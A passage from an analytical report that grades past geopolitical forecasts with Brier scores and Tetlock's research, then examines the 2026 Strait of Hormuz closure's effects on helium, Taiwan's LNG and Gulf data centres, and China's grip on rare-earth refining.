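| Stratfor, 2015 | Japan increases its naval power | Japan enlarged its navy and in 2022 planned to raise defence spending to 2% of output | Hit |
| Stratfor, 2015 | American involvement in the Middle East is minimal | American forces fought in Iraq and Syria and bombed Yemen | Miss |
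| Stratfor, 2015 | Turkey becomes the major regional power | Turkey gained influence, but no agreed measure exists | Too vague |
| Zeihan, 2014 | The United States stops upholding free trade and guarding the seas | Tariffs rose sharply in 2025, but the navy still protects shipping | Open |
| Zeihan, 2014 | China and Europe collapse | Neither has | Open |
| Zeihan, 2022 | Advanced chipmaking cannot outlast open trade | Trade became less open, and output of advanced chips grew | Too vague |

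The biggest miss was the forecast that Russia would break up. Stratfor expected Moscow to lose its authority, Karelia to seek to rejoin Finland and the Pacific regions to act on their own, and it called the security of Russia's nuclear missiles the greatest crisis of the coming decade. Instead, Russia took more land from Ukraine. The Stimson Center's *Russia Futures* (2025) reports that by June 2025 Russia's trade with China had grown nearly as large as its former trade with Europe.

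Stratfor got the result in Germany roughly right, but for the wrong reason. It expected Germany's European customers to put up trade barriers. The EU's single market survived, and economists more often blame Germany's economic troubles on the loss of cheap Russian gas and competition from Chinese manufacturers. A company that had moved its sales out of Europe because of this forecast might not have gained much.

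Other claims were hard to get wrong because they covered nearly every outcome. In 2010 Stratfor forecast that "the Iranian situation" would be under control by 2020, and called it irrelevant whether this came through military action and isolation or a political arrangement with Iran.

The early evidence on Zeihan's forecasts is mixed. American tariffs reached their highest average level since the 1930s in 2025, which few analysts expected in 2014. But from December 2023 American warships shot down missiles and drones to protect merchant ships in the Red Sea, a service that he expected the United States to stop providing. China's population has shrunk since 2022, but its economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2025 on official figures. He has also argued that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign equipment and staff. The Chinese foundry SMIC made a fairly advanced processor for the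 phone company Huawei in 2023, but it used imported Dutch lithography machines, so the case partly supports both Zeihan and his critics.

### How the companies grade themselves

Stratfor and Geopolitical Futures both publish grades for their annual forecasts. Stratfor describes *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) as "a candid internal assessment" and promises to cover misses as well as successes. Geopolitical Futures' *Forecast Tracker* for 2020 uses five grades: hit, partial hit, inconclusive, partial miss and miss. This is more than most pundits do, and it may well make the analysts more careful.

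This self-grading is still weak evidence of accuracy, because the same company writes the forecasts, decides what counts as success and sells the result, and only subscribers can read the grades. For 2020, Geopolitical Futures forecast that economic dysfunction would be the main driver of the international system. A pandemic then shut down much of the world economy. A generous grader would count the forecast as correct, while a strict one would object that the company had expected something quite different.

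The companies' summaries of their long-range records are also more favorable than the original texts. In 2015 Stratfor claimed to have predicted "the inability of Europe to survive economic crises", but further down the same page it reprinted its 2010 forecast, in which it suspected that the EU's institutions would survive. In *George Friedman's Note to Readers on New Series*, Friedman (2025) lists six forecasts for the 2020s from his 2009 book, including that Russia would fail to achieve its goals and that tensions would arise between China's regions. He leaves out Russia's collapse and China's fragmentation.

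Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for past long-range forecasts to grade and found few that he could. Many were too imprecise. For example, whether a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 was correct depends on what "reliable" means. In contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against the measured figure of about 370. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities or compared their results with those of a simple method, such as extending the trend. Forecasts from Stratfor and Geopolitical Futures have the same problems.

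### What a probability adds

Probabilities matter because they make it possible to measure overconfidence, for example with the Brier score, where lower is better. An analyst who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Over ten such forecasts, an analyst who is right nine times averages 0.09. One who is right only five times averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent.

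Friedman, Stratfor and Zeihan mostly write "will" or "we expect", so readers have to assign the probabilities themselves. If we treat each clear hit and miss in the table as an 80 per cent forecast, the six hits score 0.04 each and the five misses 0.64 each, for an average Brier score of 0.31. Counting the two partial hits as full hits improves this to 0.27. Both are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 per cent. A forecaster who always says 80 per cent has to be right about 65 per cent of the time to score 0.25.

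This calculation is only a rough guide, because another author would choose different claims and 80 per cent is a guess at what "we expect" means. If the forecasters had meant 60 per cent, the eleven clear claims would average almost exactly 0.25. The vague wording benefits forecasters, who can sound certain when they publish and later say they were less sure.

Stating a forecast in words also loses information, even when the forecaster is honest. *Value of Precision* (2017) took numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced them with coarser categories that matched common verbal expressions, including those intelligence analysts are told to use. Accuracy fell consistently, and the loss did not depend on short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

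### Tetlock's measured records

Tetlock has collected forecasts that come with probabilities, deadlines and a comparison group. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he questioned 284 people who made a living from commenting or advising on politics and economics, mostly about events one to five years away. The experts beat chance, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the popular summary that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. However, the experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or simple extrapolation from base rates on matters such as changes of leader. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Tetlock also found that experts who explained most things through one big idea forecast worse than those who borrowed from several, which is a reason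 for caution about starting every forecast from geography.

The 2024 study returned to some questions from that project whose 25-year deadlines had just passed. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 forecasters, 4 of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters, 11 of them proliferation specialists, about a similar list. He also asked them about 40 possible border changes and secessions, a subject in which 9 of them specialized.

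These topics resemble the ones Friedman writes about in that they change slowly and an informed person can see roughly where the danger lies. The researchers left out countries such as Iceland because including them would have made the task too easy. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a declaration (Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds, and India in the first), and the event asked about occurred in 9 of the 40 border questions.

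The table below gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate only" column shows the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed.

| Question | Share that changed | Base rate only | Other forecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
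| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Proliferation specialists clearly had some forecasting skill. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases that went nuclear and 9 per cent to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms: when they put the chance above half, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. The base-rate figures were calculated in hindsight, which makes them harder to beat.

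Border specialists had no advantage. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On the hardest nuclear task, forecasting 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89. The score on the easiest border task, forecasting 5 years ahead, was 0.86.

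This applies to the predicted break-ups of China and Russia, which concern borders. Russia was on Tetlock's list of possible secessions. Over ten years, 13 per cent of the cases on the border list changed, a figure anyone could have worked out by 2015. A forecaster who gave Russia's fragmentation a 13 per cent chance would have scored 0.02, against 0.64 for someone who took Stratfor's wording to mean 80 per cent (lower is better).

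One specialist's reasoning from 1997 suggests where the nuclear advantage came from. The specialist wrote that many states could build a bomb, but powerful forces deterred most of them. The likely exceptions were India, Pakistan and North Korea, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions. This forecast combined technical ability with a judgement about which states wanted the weapon badly enough to accept the consequences. A list of chip suppliers needs a similar judgement about motivation before it can be used to forecast a cut-off.

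Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study has serious limits. The samples were tiny, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of 10 per cent, so forecasters had to round small risks up or down, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The researchers chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, in what they call "a placid period of history". The result shows that some 25-year forecasts can beat a base rate, but it gives no reason to expect the same for chips, where the technology changes much faster.

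In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought*, Tetlock (2024) thinks it unfair to reject a theory of international relations because its supporters forecast badly, since a theory describes what happens when other things are equal, and they never are. But he thinks it reasonable to check the record of theorists who give policy advice, because it shows how much weight their predictions deserve. By that standard, Friedman could be a poor guide to the next ten years even if geography is important to world politics.

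### Direction without dates

Defenders of the method say that it forecasts the direction of events but not their dates. Friedman claims only to predict the direction a nation will take, and Stratfor says it forecast China's weakness too early. In *The Perils of Forecasting*, Robert Kaplan (2021), a writer who has worked for Stratfor, concedes that such theories, including his own, were partly wrong, but complains that critics focus on the 20 per cent that a good theory gets wrong. He writes that often the best a theory can do is leave people "a bit less surprised about the future".

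The table partly supports this. China did slow down, Russia pushed west, and Japan rearmed. Friedman deserves credit for writing in 2009 that he expected Russia to move on Ukraine. Most people were surprised when it took Crimea five years later.

But many of the trends that were forecast correctly were already visible. By 2015, China's growth had been falling for several years, its government's anti-corruption campaign was under way, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. In a talk about his book *The Next 100 Years*, Friedman (2009) rejected as wrongheaded the assumption "that the future will be like now only more so", and criticised the CIA for drawing straight lines when it called India and China emerging powers. The straight-line forecast for China has been much more accurate than his forecast of a break-up. Most of the clear misses in the table are predictions of a sharp break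 from existing trends, such as a war with Japan or the end of the Russian Federation, and these would have been the most valuable forecasts if they had come true.

Predicting direction is also easier than it sounds. If a quantity can rise, fall or stay about the same, a random guess is right a third of the time.

Without a deadline, moreover, almost any forecast of a disaster will probably come true. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

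P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

If Russia had a 2 per cent chance of fragmenting each year (an invented figure), the chance would be 18 per cent over 10 years, 40 per cent over 25 and 87 per cent over a century. An analyst who says that Russia will fragment eventually is therefore likely to be right, but the forecast is of little use to a reader making a decision this decade. Geopolitical Futures has also forecast that Russia will become a confederation or even break into separate parts by 2040, which allows fifteen years more than Stratfor did. Under these assumptions, the later deadline alone makes the forecast about twice as likely to come true.

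The defence also does not explain why the predicted events did not follow from the conditions, most of which lasted. Japan still imports nearly all its oil by sea, Russia still depends heavily on energy exports, and China's interior is still poorer than its coast. Mackinder's forecast failed partly because new technology changed the value of a place. Friedman and Stratfor instead underestimated how many ways governments under pressure could respond. Japan kept its alliance with the United States and bought oil under American protection. When Europe cut its purchases of Russian oil after 2022, Russia turned to other buyers, selling more of it to China and India.

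Stratfor's 2015 forecast also measured the wrong condition. It called insularity the greatest advantage of the United States, because exports made up only 9 per cent of the economy, and judged that the country could easily do without the industrial products it imported. It discussed phones only as a low-wage assembly industry that was leaving China. In 2022 Congress set aside about $52 billion to bring chipmaking home, largely because American companies could get their most advanced processors made only in Asia. The trade figures were accurate, but trade's share of national output does not show whether a cheap import has a substitute.

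## The closing of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Chip factories cannot run without helium, which has no substitute and makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost of a processed silicon wafer. Before 2026 about a third of the world's supply came from Qatar, whose only sea route to the ocean is the Strait of Hormuz, a channel between Iran and Oman that narrows to 34 kilometres. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil also passed through the strait, as did a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which Taiwan burns to generate electricity. Because the strait's location is fixed, its closure in 2026 is a good test of whether geography can be used to predict where the supply of AI compute will come under attack.

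### From the first strikes to December

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned ships by radio not to enter the strait. They attacked several tankers over the next few days and declared the strait closed. From 5 March insurers withdrew the liability cover that most shipowners need before they will sail. Iran also laid mines and jammed satellite navigation, but it never had to block the channel physically, because the risk kept most owners away.

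A ceasefire on 8 April did not reopen the strait, and five days later the United States began its own blockade of Iranian ports. In early May International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Remains Heavily Restricted Amid US-Iran Clashes* counted three ships in 24 hours, about 5 per cent of normal. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, and traffic briefly recovered, averaging 34 commodity carriers a day over the next three weeks (Avcioglu, 2026, *Hormuz traffic nearly halts as renewed US-Iran strikes rattle energy shipping*). Then attackers hit more ships, including a Qatari LNG carrier, and the truce collapsed on 8 July. The United States restored its blockade the following week.

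Estimates of how closed the strait is vary with the measure used. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that crossings by ships broadcasting their position fell to 6 per cent of the pre-war level. In late November American naval data showed about 32 assisted crossings a day, or 23 per cent of the 2025 average of 138 ships a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). But Gulf oil exports in the first 25 days of November were at 83 per cent of their pre-war level, Ghaddar and Adomaitis report in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*.

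According to Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount*, about two-thirds of the region's oil still goes through the strait. Tankers cross at night with their transponders off, along an American-protected lane off Oman, and transfer the oil to other tankers waiting outside. The other third travels by pipeline to ports beyond the strait. Attackers hit at least 33 vessels in November, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

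A forecaster who wrote in 2025 that "Iran will close the strait next year" would therefore be right by one measure and largely wrong by another. In *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (1 October 2026), the shipping-data company Kpler estimated that crude flows were near pre-war levels but forecast no full reopening within six months.

### Why helium stopped when oil kept moving

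Two of Qatar's three helium plants extract helium from the waste stream of LNG plants, as the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth explains in Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*. LNG leaves Qatar only by tanker, so when the tankers stop, the onshore storage tanks fill up and the LNG plants shut down, along with the helium plants. Helium travels in refrigerated containers that trucks could in principle carry across Saudi Arabia, but with the LNG plants idle, there is little helium to load.

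Iranian drones forced Qatar's main gas complex, Ras Laffan, to stop production on 2 March, and missiles damaged it later that month. According to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo for the French institute Ifri, the strikes cut Qatar's helium exports by about 14 per cent and its LNG export capacity by about 17 per cent, with repairs to the LNG capacity expected to take three to five years.

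The damage to Qatar's plants accounts for much less of the lost helium than the closed route does. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, or 33 per cent, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Losing 14 per cent of that removes about 9 million cubic metres, less than 5 per cent of world supply. Undamaged plants could produce the other 28 percentage points if LNG tankers could sail. Kornbluth accordingly said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end "tomorrow" if the strait opened. He was more cautious in March, allowing at least two further months for moving containers back into place.

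### Thirty per cent lost, fifteen per cent spare

Before the war the helium market had a surplus. Kornbluth estimated in Scientific American that a 30 per cent loss of global capacity, less the 15 per cent surplus, gave a net shortage of around 15 per cent.

If world capacity is 100 units and 15 are surplus, users want 85. Losing 30 units leaves 70, which is 15 units short, or 18 per cent of demand. With Qatar's full 33 per cent share offline, the gap is 18 units, or 21 per cent of demand. Both figures assume that producers can use all the spare capacity.

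The effect on chips then depends on which buyers' supplies are cut. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* cites a trade association as saying that the semiconductor industry uses about a fifth of the world's helium, which is 17 of the 85 units. If suppliers serve chipmakers in full from the 70 units still available, everyone else gets 53 units instead of 68, a cut of 22 per cent.

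Helium suppliers are allowed to favour critical uses in a shortage, and Kornbluth expected them to give medical scanners and chips high priority and party balloons the lowest. Research laboratories have done badly. A supplier told one at the University of Chicago, which uses helium in machines that help develop cancer drugs, that it would get half of what it had used the year before.

Chipmakers can also outbid almost any other buyer of helium because, as with gallium, the price matters little to them. Spot prices had tripled by the autumn, according to CBS News. But helium makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost of a wafer, so a tripling adds less than 2 per cent, even for a factory that buys all its helium on the spot market.

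But world averages understate how much Taiwan and South Korea depend on Gulf helium. Simorre found that Qatar supplied about 86 per cent of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025, using a customs category that is mostly helium but includes other noble gases. *AI & Data Centers* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, puts the share from the whole Gulf at 69 per cent. On either figure, Taiwan would have lost most of its supply if nobody had rerouted containers to it. The industry has only about 2,000 of these containers, and *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reports that about 200 were stranded when the war began.

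### The alarms of March and what followed

In mid-March, Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* made a possible delay in logistics sound like a countdown for chip factories. The two weeks came from Kornbluth, who had said that if the outage lasted longer than that, gas distributors might have to move their equipment and revalidate suppliers, which could take months.

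| Alarm in March 2026 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 30% of world helium goes offline | Still cut off in November |
| Helium prices rise by 40 to 100% | Spot prices had tripled by autumn |
| Chip factories use up their stocks within weeks | No reported closure of a chip plant by November, but rationing at one American chipmaker |
| TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix struggle to keep producing | TSMC saw "no significant impact" in April |

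Warnings about helium proved correct, but the predicted disruption to chip production has not appeared so far. The evidence on chip output is indirect. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), a chemistry professor reported hearing of no plant shutdowns. This is weak evidence, but a stoppage at TSMC or SK Hynix would have been hard to hide. The Asia Group had judged in June that the helium scare was "overstated in the near term".

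Chip prices are poor evidence of a helium shortage, because they were already rising steeply before the war. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* quotes an April note in which managers at the investment company BlackRock reported that prices for some components had risen 17-fold over the past year. They attributed the rise to demand from data centres and defence. Most of that year came before the war, which supports their explanation.

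Stockpiles covered the first weeks, while helium that had left Qatar before the war was still arriving. Chip factories had kept only a few days' supply until the pandemic, after which they began to stockpile. SK Hynix said in March that it had diversified its suppliers and secured sufficient inventory, but outsiders cannot tell from this how many weeks the inventory would last. Stored helium leaks at between 0.1 and 1 per cent a month, according to a consultant in Scientific American, so even at the faster rate a store would lose only about 6 per cent in six months.

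Suppliers then diverted helium from elsewhere. Air Liquide, a French company that supplies TSMC, planned to draw on its underground stores in Europe. American helium exports rose 70 per cent after the war began, and by July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The shift took four months, which is consistent with the months a chip factory needs to approve a new supplier's gas.

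Sources disagree about how much helium recycling helped. Simorre cites a Taiwanese research institute for recovery rates of up to 80 or 90 per cent at TSMC, which expanded its recycling after earlier shortages. A materials consultant told Scientific American that chipmakers do not use closed-loop recycling at all. The two may be describing different companies, or the higher figure may apply only to the helium that TSMC captures. If TSMC did recover 80 per cent of all the helium it used, it would need only a fifth as much new helium, and losing Qatar's supply would have been a modest problem.

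Smaller chipmakers have less protection. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota company that makes chips for cars, data-centre servers and the American military, buys helium from three suppliers, one of which has rationed its supply. Simorre reported in April that some industry observers expected shortages of cheaper chips, such as those in cars and consumer electronics, if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter. It has now lasted that long, so those shortages could still occur.

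The shortage also led China to impose a temporary ban on helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, reads this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the trouble in the Middle East to ease quickly. China had supplied only about 5 per cent of Taiwan's helium imports, so the direct loss was small. But a forecaster who watched only for Iranian actions in the strait would have missed the ban.

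### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

Chip factories need a lot of electricity, and Taiwan generated nearly 48 per cent of its power from imported LNG in 2025. Qatar supplied 33.7 per cent of that LNG, so Qatari gas provided about 16 per cent of the island's electricity (0.48 × 0.337).

Taiwan requires its gas importer to hold at least 11 days of supply. That is how long the gas would last if every delivery stopped, as it might in a blockade of Taiwan. Closing Hormuz stops only the Qatari deliveries, about a third of the total, so the same reserve would last about 33 days (11/0.337) even if the importer found no replacement.

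CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, bought replacement cargoes from the United States and Australia, some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. The Japanese and South Korean governments reportedly cooperated, partly because they wanted Taiwan's chip factories to keep running. By early April, Taiwan's government had secured supplies for April and May and was completing arrangements for June.

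Taiwan's economics ministry expected CPC's extra costs for oil and gas to reach about $6.5 billion by June or July. Taipower, the state electricity company, estimated its own at $2.8 to 2.9 billion for the year. In April CPC raised the price of gas by almost 42 per cent for power stations but only 5 per cent for industrial users. The government, with local elections due in November, promised not to pass the increase on to electricity customers. Public money therefore largely shielded the chipmakers from the price shock, and Simorre points out that this leaves CPC and Taipower with less to spend on storage and a sturdier grid.

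Taiwan's own policies had created much of this exposure. It was phasing out nuclear power and cutting back on coal, and in June 2024 it signed a 27-year LNG contract with QatarEnergy, Qatar's state energy company. Such contracts protect a buyer against price swings, but they do not help when the seller cannot deliver. Since the war began, Taiwan has applied to renew the licence of a nuclear plant it shut in 2025, and it plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10 per cent to 15–20 per cent by 2029.

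### Data centres within range

On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. These sites mostly ran ordinary cloud services for banks, businesses and government offices. The much larger AI campuses that Gulf governments had agreed to build with American companies were still mostly under construction.

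The strait had little to do with these attacks. The data centres were exposed because they stood within range of cheap drones. A forecaster working in 2015 could have measured that distance correctly, but the targets did not exist yet. Amazon opened its Bahrain data centres in 2019 and those in the Emirates in 2022.

For data centres elsewhere, the war mostly meant higher costs. The Asia Group reports that aluminium prices were 20 to 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, partly because of disruption in the Gulf, and that more expensive sulphur was raising the cost of refining copper. It considers these combined increases a bigger threat than helium shortages, especially if inflation keeps interest rates high while technology companies borrow to build. About half of the American data centres planned for 2026 reportedly face delay or cancellation, but this is only loosely connected to rising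 costs, since the reported cause is that transformers and switchgear can take three to five years to arrive.

### Who had named the strait

Almost everyone who studied energy security had named Hormuz as a likely site of conflict. American and Iranian forces fought there in 1988, and Iran threatened to close the strait in 2011 and 2012. Before the attack in February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Donald Trump that Iran might close it. He thought Iran would probably give in before doing so, and that the American military could reopen the strait if Iran did close it. Stratfor was less useful, having forecast in 2010 that the Iranian problem would be under control by 2020.

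Predicting the year was much harder. Iran did not close the strait in any of the 46 years from 1980 to 2025, despite a long war with Iraq in which both sides attacked tankers. A common way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened is to add one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, which gives 1/48, or about 2 per cent a year. A forecaster who gave 2 per cent for 2026 would have a Brier score of 0.96.

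Knowing that a war was coming would have improved the forecast only somewhat. The United States had attacked Iranian forces or territory directly in 1988 and in June 2025, and Iran kept the strait open both times. The same rule gives a 25 per cent chance of closure after a third attack, and a score of 0.56. The strait's geography didn't change between June 2025 and February 2026, so it doesn't explain why Iran closed the strait in 2026 but not in 2025. The most likely reason is that the attackers killed Iran's leader this time, which gave his successors much less reason to hold back.

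The useful warnings came late, from people's actions. Between 15 and 20 February, Iran exported oil at three times its normal rate and drew down its stores. In the days before the strikes, the cost of insuring a ship against war for one passage rose from 0.125 per cent of its value to between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent.

Some people had also connected helium supply to chipmaking. In 2017 Saudi Arabia closed its land border with Qatar, which then exported its helium by road, and Qatar had to shut its helium plants for several weeks. That closure showed that Qatar's supply could be interrupted. The American chip industry's trade association told the US Geological Survey in 2023 that a disruption of helium supply would probably cause shocks to chipmaking worldwide. The association was right to worry about helium but, at least so far, overestimated how much a year without Qatari helium would hurt the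 largest chipmakers.

Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports rose from 46 per cent to nearly 88 per cent in the four years to 2025, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Qatari helium was plentiful and cheap, and the Strait of Hormuz had always been open. An analyst who treated this dependence as fixed in 2025 would have been relying on a pattern that was only a few years old and had ended by July 2026.

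## China's hold on rare earths, 2010 to 2026

Taiwan found new helium suppliers within four months of losing supplies from Qatar. But buyers of rare earths have been looking for alternatives to China since 2010, and China still refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic, optical and catalytic properties. The strongest permanent magnets contain them, and these magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines and many other machines. ASML uses several rare earths in the lithography machines that print AI chips.

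### Common ores, scarce refineries

Despite their name, most rare earths are fairly abundant in the earth's crust. They are hard to refine because they occur together in the same ores and are so chemically similar that separating them takes a long, costly series of steps. Most of the ores also contain radioactive thorium. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) attributes the concentration of refining in China to these technical and environmental difficulties rather than to scarcity.

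Geology matters more for the heavy rare earths than for the light ones. The heavy ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Their cheapest source is a type of clay, and for decades China had the only developed deposits of it. Miners in Myanmar now dig similar clay, but they send the product to China for refining.

The Chinese government built the rest of the country's position over several decades (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025, *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*). It began promoting rare-earth mining in 1975, refunded export taxes from 1985 and barred foreigners from owning mines in 1990. Chinese producers also had low wages and lax environmental rules. Between 1990 and 2000 their output rose from 16,000 to 73,000 tonnes a year, while output elsewhere fell from 44,000 to 16,000. Refineries in France and Japan began to shut, and the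 Mountain Pass mine in California, the world's main source until the mid-1980s, eventually shut too.

| Stage | China's share around 2010 | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves in the ground | about half | about half |
| Mining | 98% | about 60% |
| Refining | about 97% | about 91% |
| Neodymium magnets | about 75% | more than 90% |

The reserve shares are US Geological Survey estimates. The 2010 figures for refining and magnets come from the US Government Accountability Office, and the latest magnet figure comes from the International Energy Agency. Since 2010, China's share of mining has fallen by more than a third, but its share of refining has barely fallen and its share of magnet-making has grown. Mining data alone would have led a forecaster to conclude that China's hold on rare earths was weakening.

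### The dispute with Japan

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, citing illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Reports soon followed that China had stopped all rare-earth shipments to Japan. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and the consultancy Sinolytics still calls the ban "alleged".

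Japan released the captain on 24 September, within days of the first press reports of a ban. The reported ban may have contributed to his release, but China had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so nobody can say how much.

By 2011 the prices of terbium and europium had risen about tenfold and that of cerium 45-fold. By comparison, oil prices quadrupled in 1974. The dispute with Japan explains only part of the rise, since the quota cut came two months before the collision and China added export tariffs and further quotas in the first half of 2011. Some companies had stocks but would not sell them because they feared they could not replace them.

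Governments responded with a trade case and investment outside China. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada took China to the World Trade Organization in 2012 over its export quotas. China argued that it was conserving a natural resource, but the panel found that the quotas served its industrial policy and ruled against it in 2014. China removed the quotas in 2015 and replaced them with export licences. Japan's state resource agency and the trading company Sojitz had meanwhile put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner with a refinery in Malaysia. Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

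These efforts did not protect Japan from a second cut-off. In late 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japanese forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Early in 2026 China stopped all exports of certain critical raw materials to Japan, according to the EU's security research institute, EUISS (2026). The institute regards the halt as a punishment meant to deter others.

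### How substitution sets the strength of a chokepoint

Economists measure ease of substitution with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the others, buyers use σ per cent less of it relative to the others. If σ is zero, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so half the input allows only half the output.

The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a forecast of lost output. Let M be the quantity of the restricted input, L the quantity of everything else, and θ the share of total cost that the restricted input makes up at the start. With a subscript 0 for the quantities before the restriction, output Y is given by

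Y/Y₀ = [θ(M/M₀)^ρ + (1 − θ)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose the input makes up 1 per cent of a factory's costs and a foreign government halves the factory's supply of it, while all other inputs stay the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Halving the input gives 0.5⁻¹ = 2, so the bracket equals 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 = 1.01, and output falls to 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent of its former level.

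If σ is 0.1, then ρ is −9. Since 0.5⁻⁹ = 512, the bracket equals 5.12 + 0.99 = 6.11, and output falls to 6.11^(−1/9), or 82 per cent of its former level. The factory loses 18 per cent of its output instead of 1 per cent, although the input's share of its budget is the same in both cases.

| Elasticity | Output lost if supply halves | Output lost if supply falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 2% |
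| 0.5 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 83% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |

The table also shows that the effect of a moderate cut can be a poor guide to the effect of a severe one. At an elasticity of 0.2, a factory loses very little output when its supply falls by half, but two-thirds of its output when supply falls by 90 per cent.

The prices of 2010 and 2011 give a rough idea of where rare earths belong in this table. In the same function, the input's relative price rises by a factor of (M₀/M)^(1/σ). Alfaro and colleagues estimate that world supply fell by about 30,000 tonnes from roughly 130,000. A tenfold price rise then implies an elasticity of about 0.11, and a 45-fold rise about 0.07. The true elasticities were probably higher, because buyers were hoarding and because supply fell more outside China than in the world as a whole. Alfaro and colleagues also used patents and prices to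 estimate the elasticity between rare earths and labour, and found it well below 1 in many industries.

### Why time helps the buyer

When a supplier stops selling, a factory at first has only its stocks and existing designs. Over several months it can test another supplier's material, get it approved and adjust its process, which Defence24's *Chinese sanctions and their impact on European supply chains* describes as costly for specialised materials. Over several years engineers can redesign the product, for example by replacing the rare-earth magnets in a car motor with ferrite ones, which contain no rare earths but make the motor about 30 per cent heavier. The measured elasticity is therefore low just after a cut-off and rises with time.

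Engineers can also learn to get more out of each gram, which multiplies M in the formula by an efficiency factor. Akimitsu's figure for rare-earth use per unit, nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level, corresponds to a factor of about 1.4. Half the old supply would then count as 71 per cent of it in the formula, and at an elasticity of 0.1 the loss of output would shrink from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. A gain of this size can undo most of the harm from a restriction if it comes before the factory closes.

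### Did the restrictions push innovation elsewhere?

Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the restrictions of 2010 caused this kind of innovation. They calculated how much of each of five rare earths a manufacturing industry needs, including what its suppliers use. They then multiplied each quantity by an index of how hard that element is to replace, based on expert assessments of 2008 technology. Dysprosium is among the hardest to replace and samarium among the easiest, so an industry that needs a lot of dysprosium counts as highly exposed.

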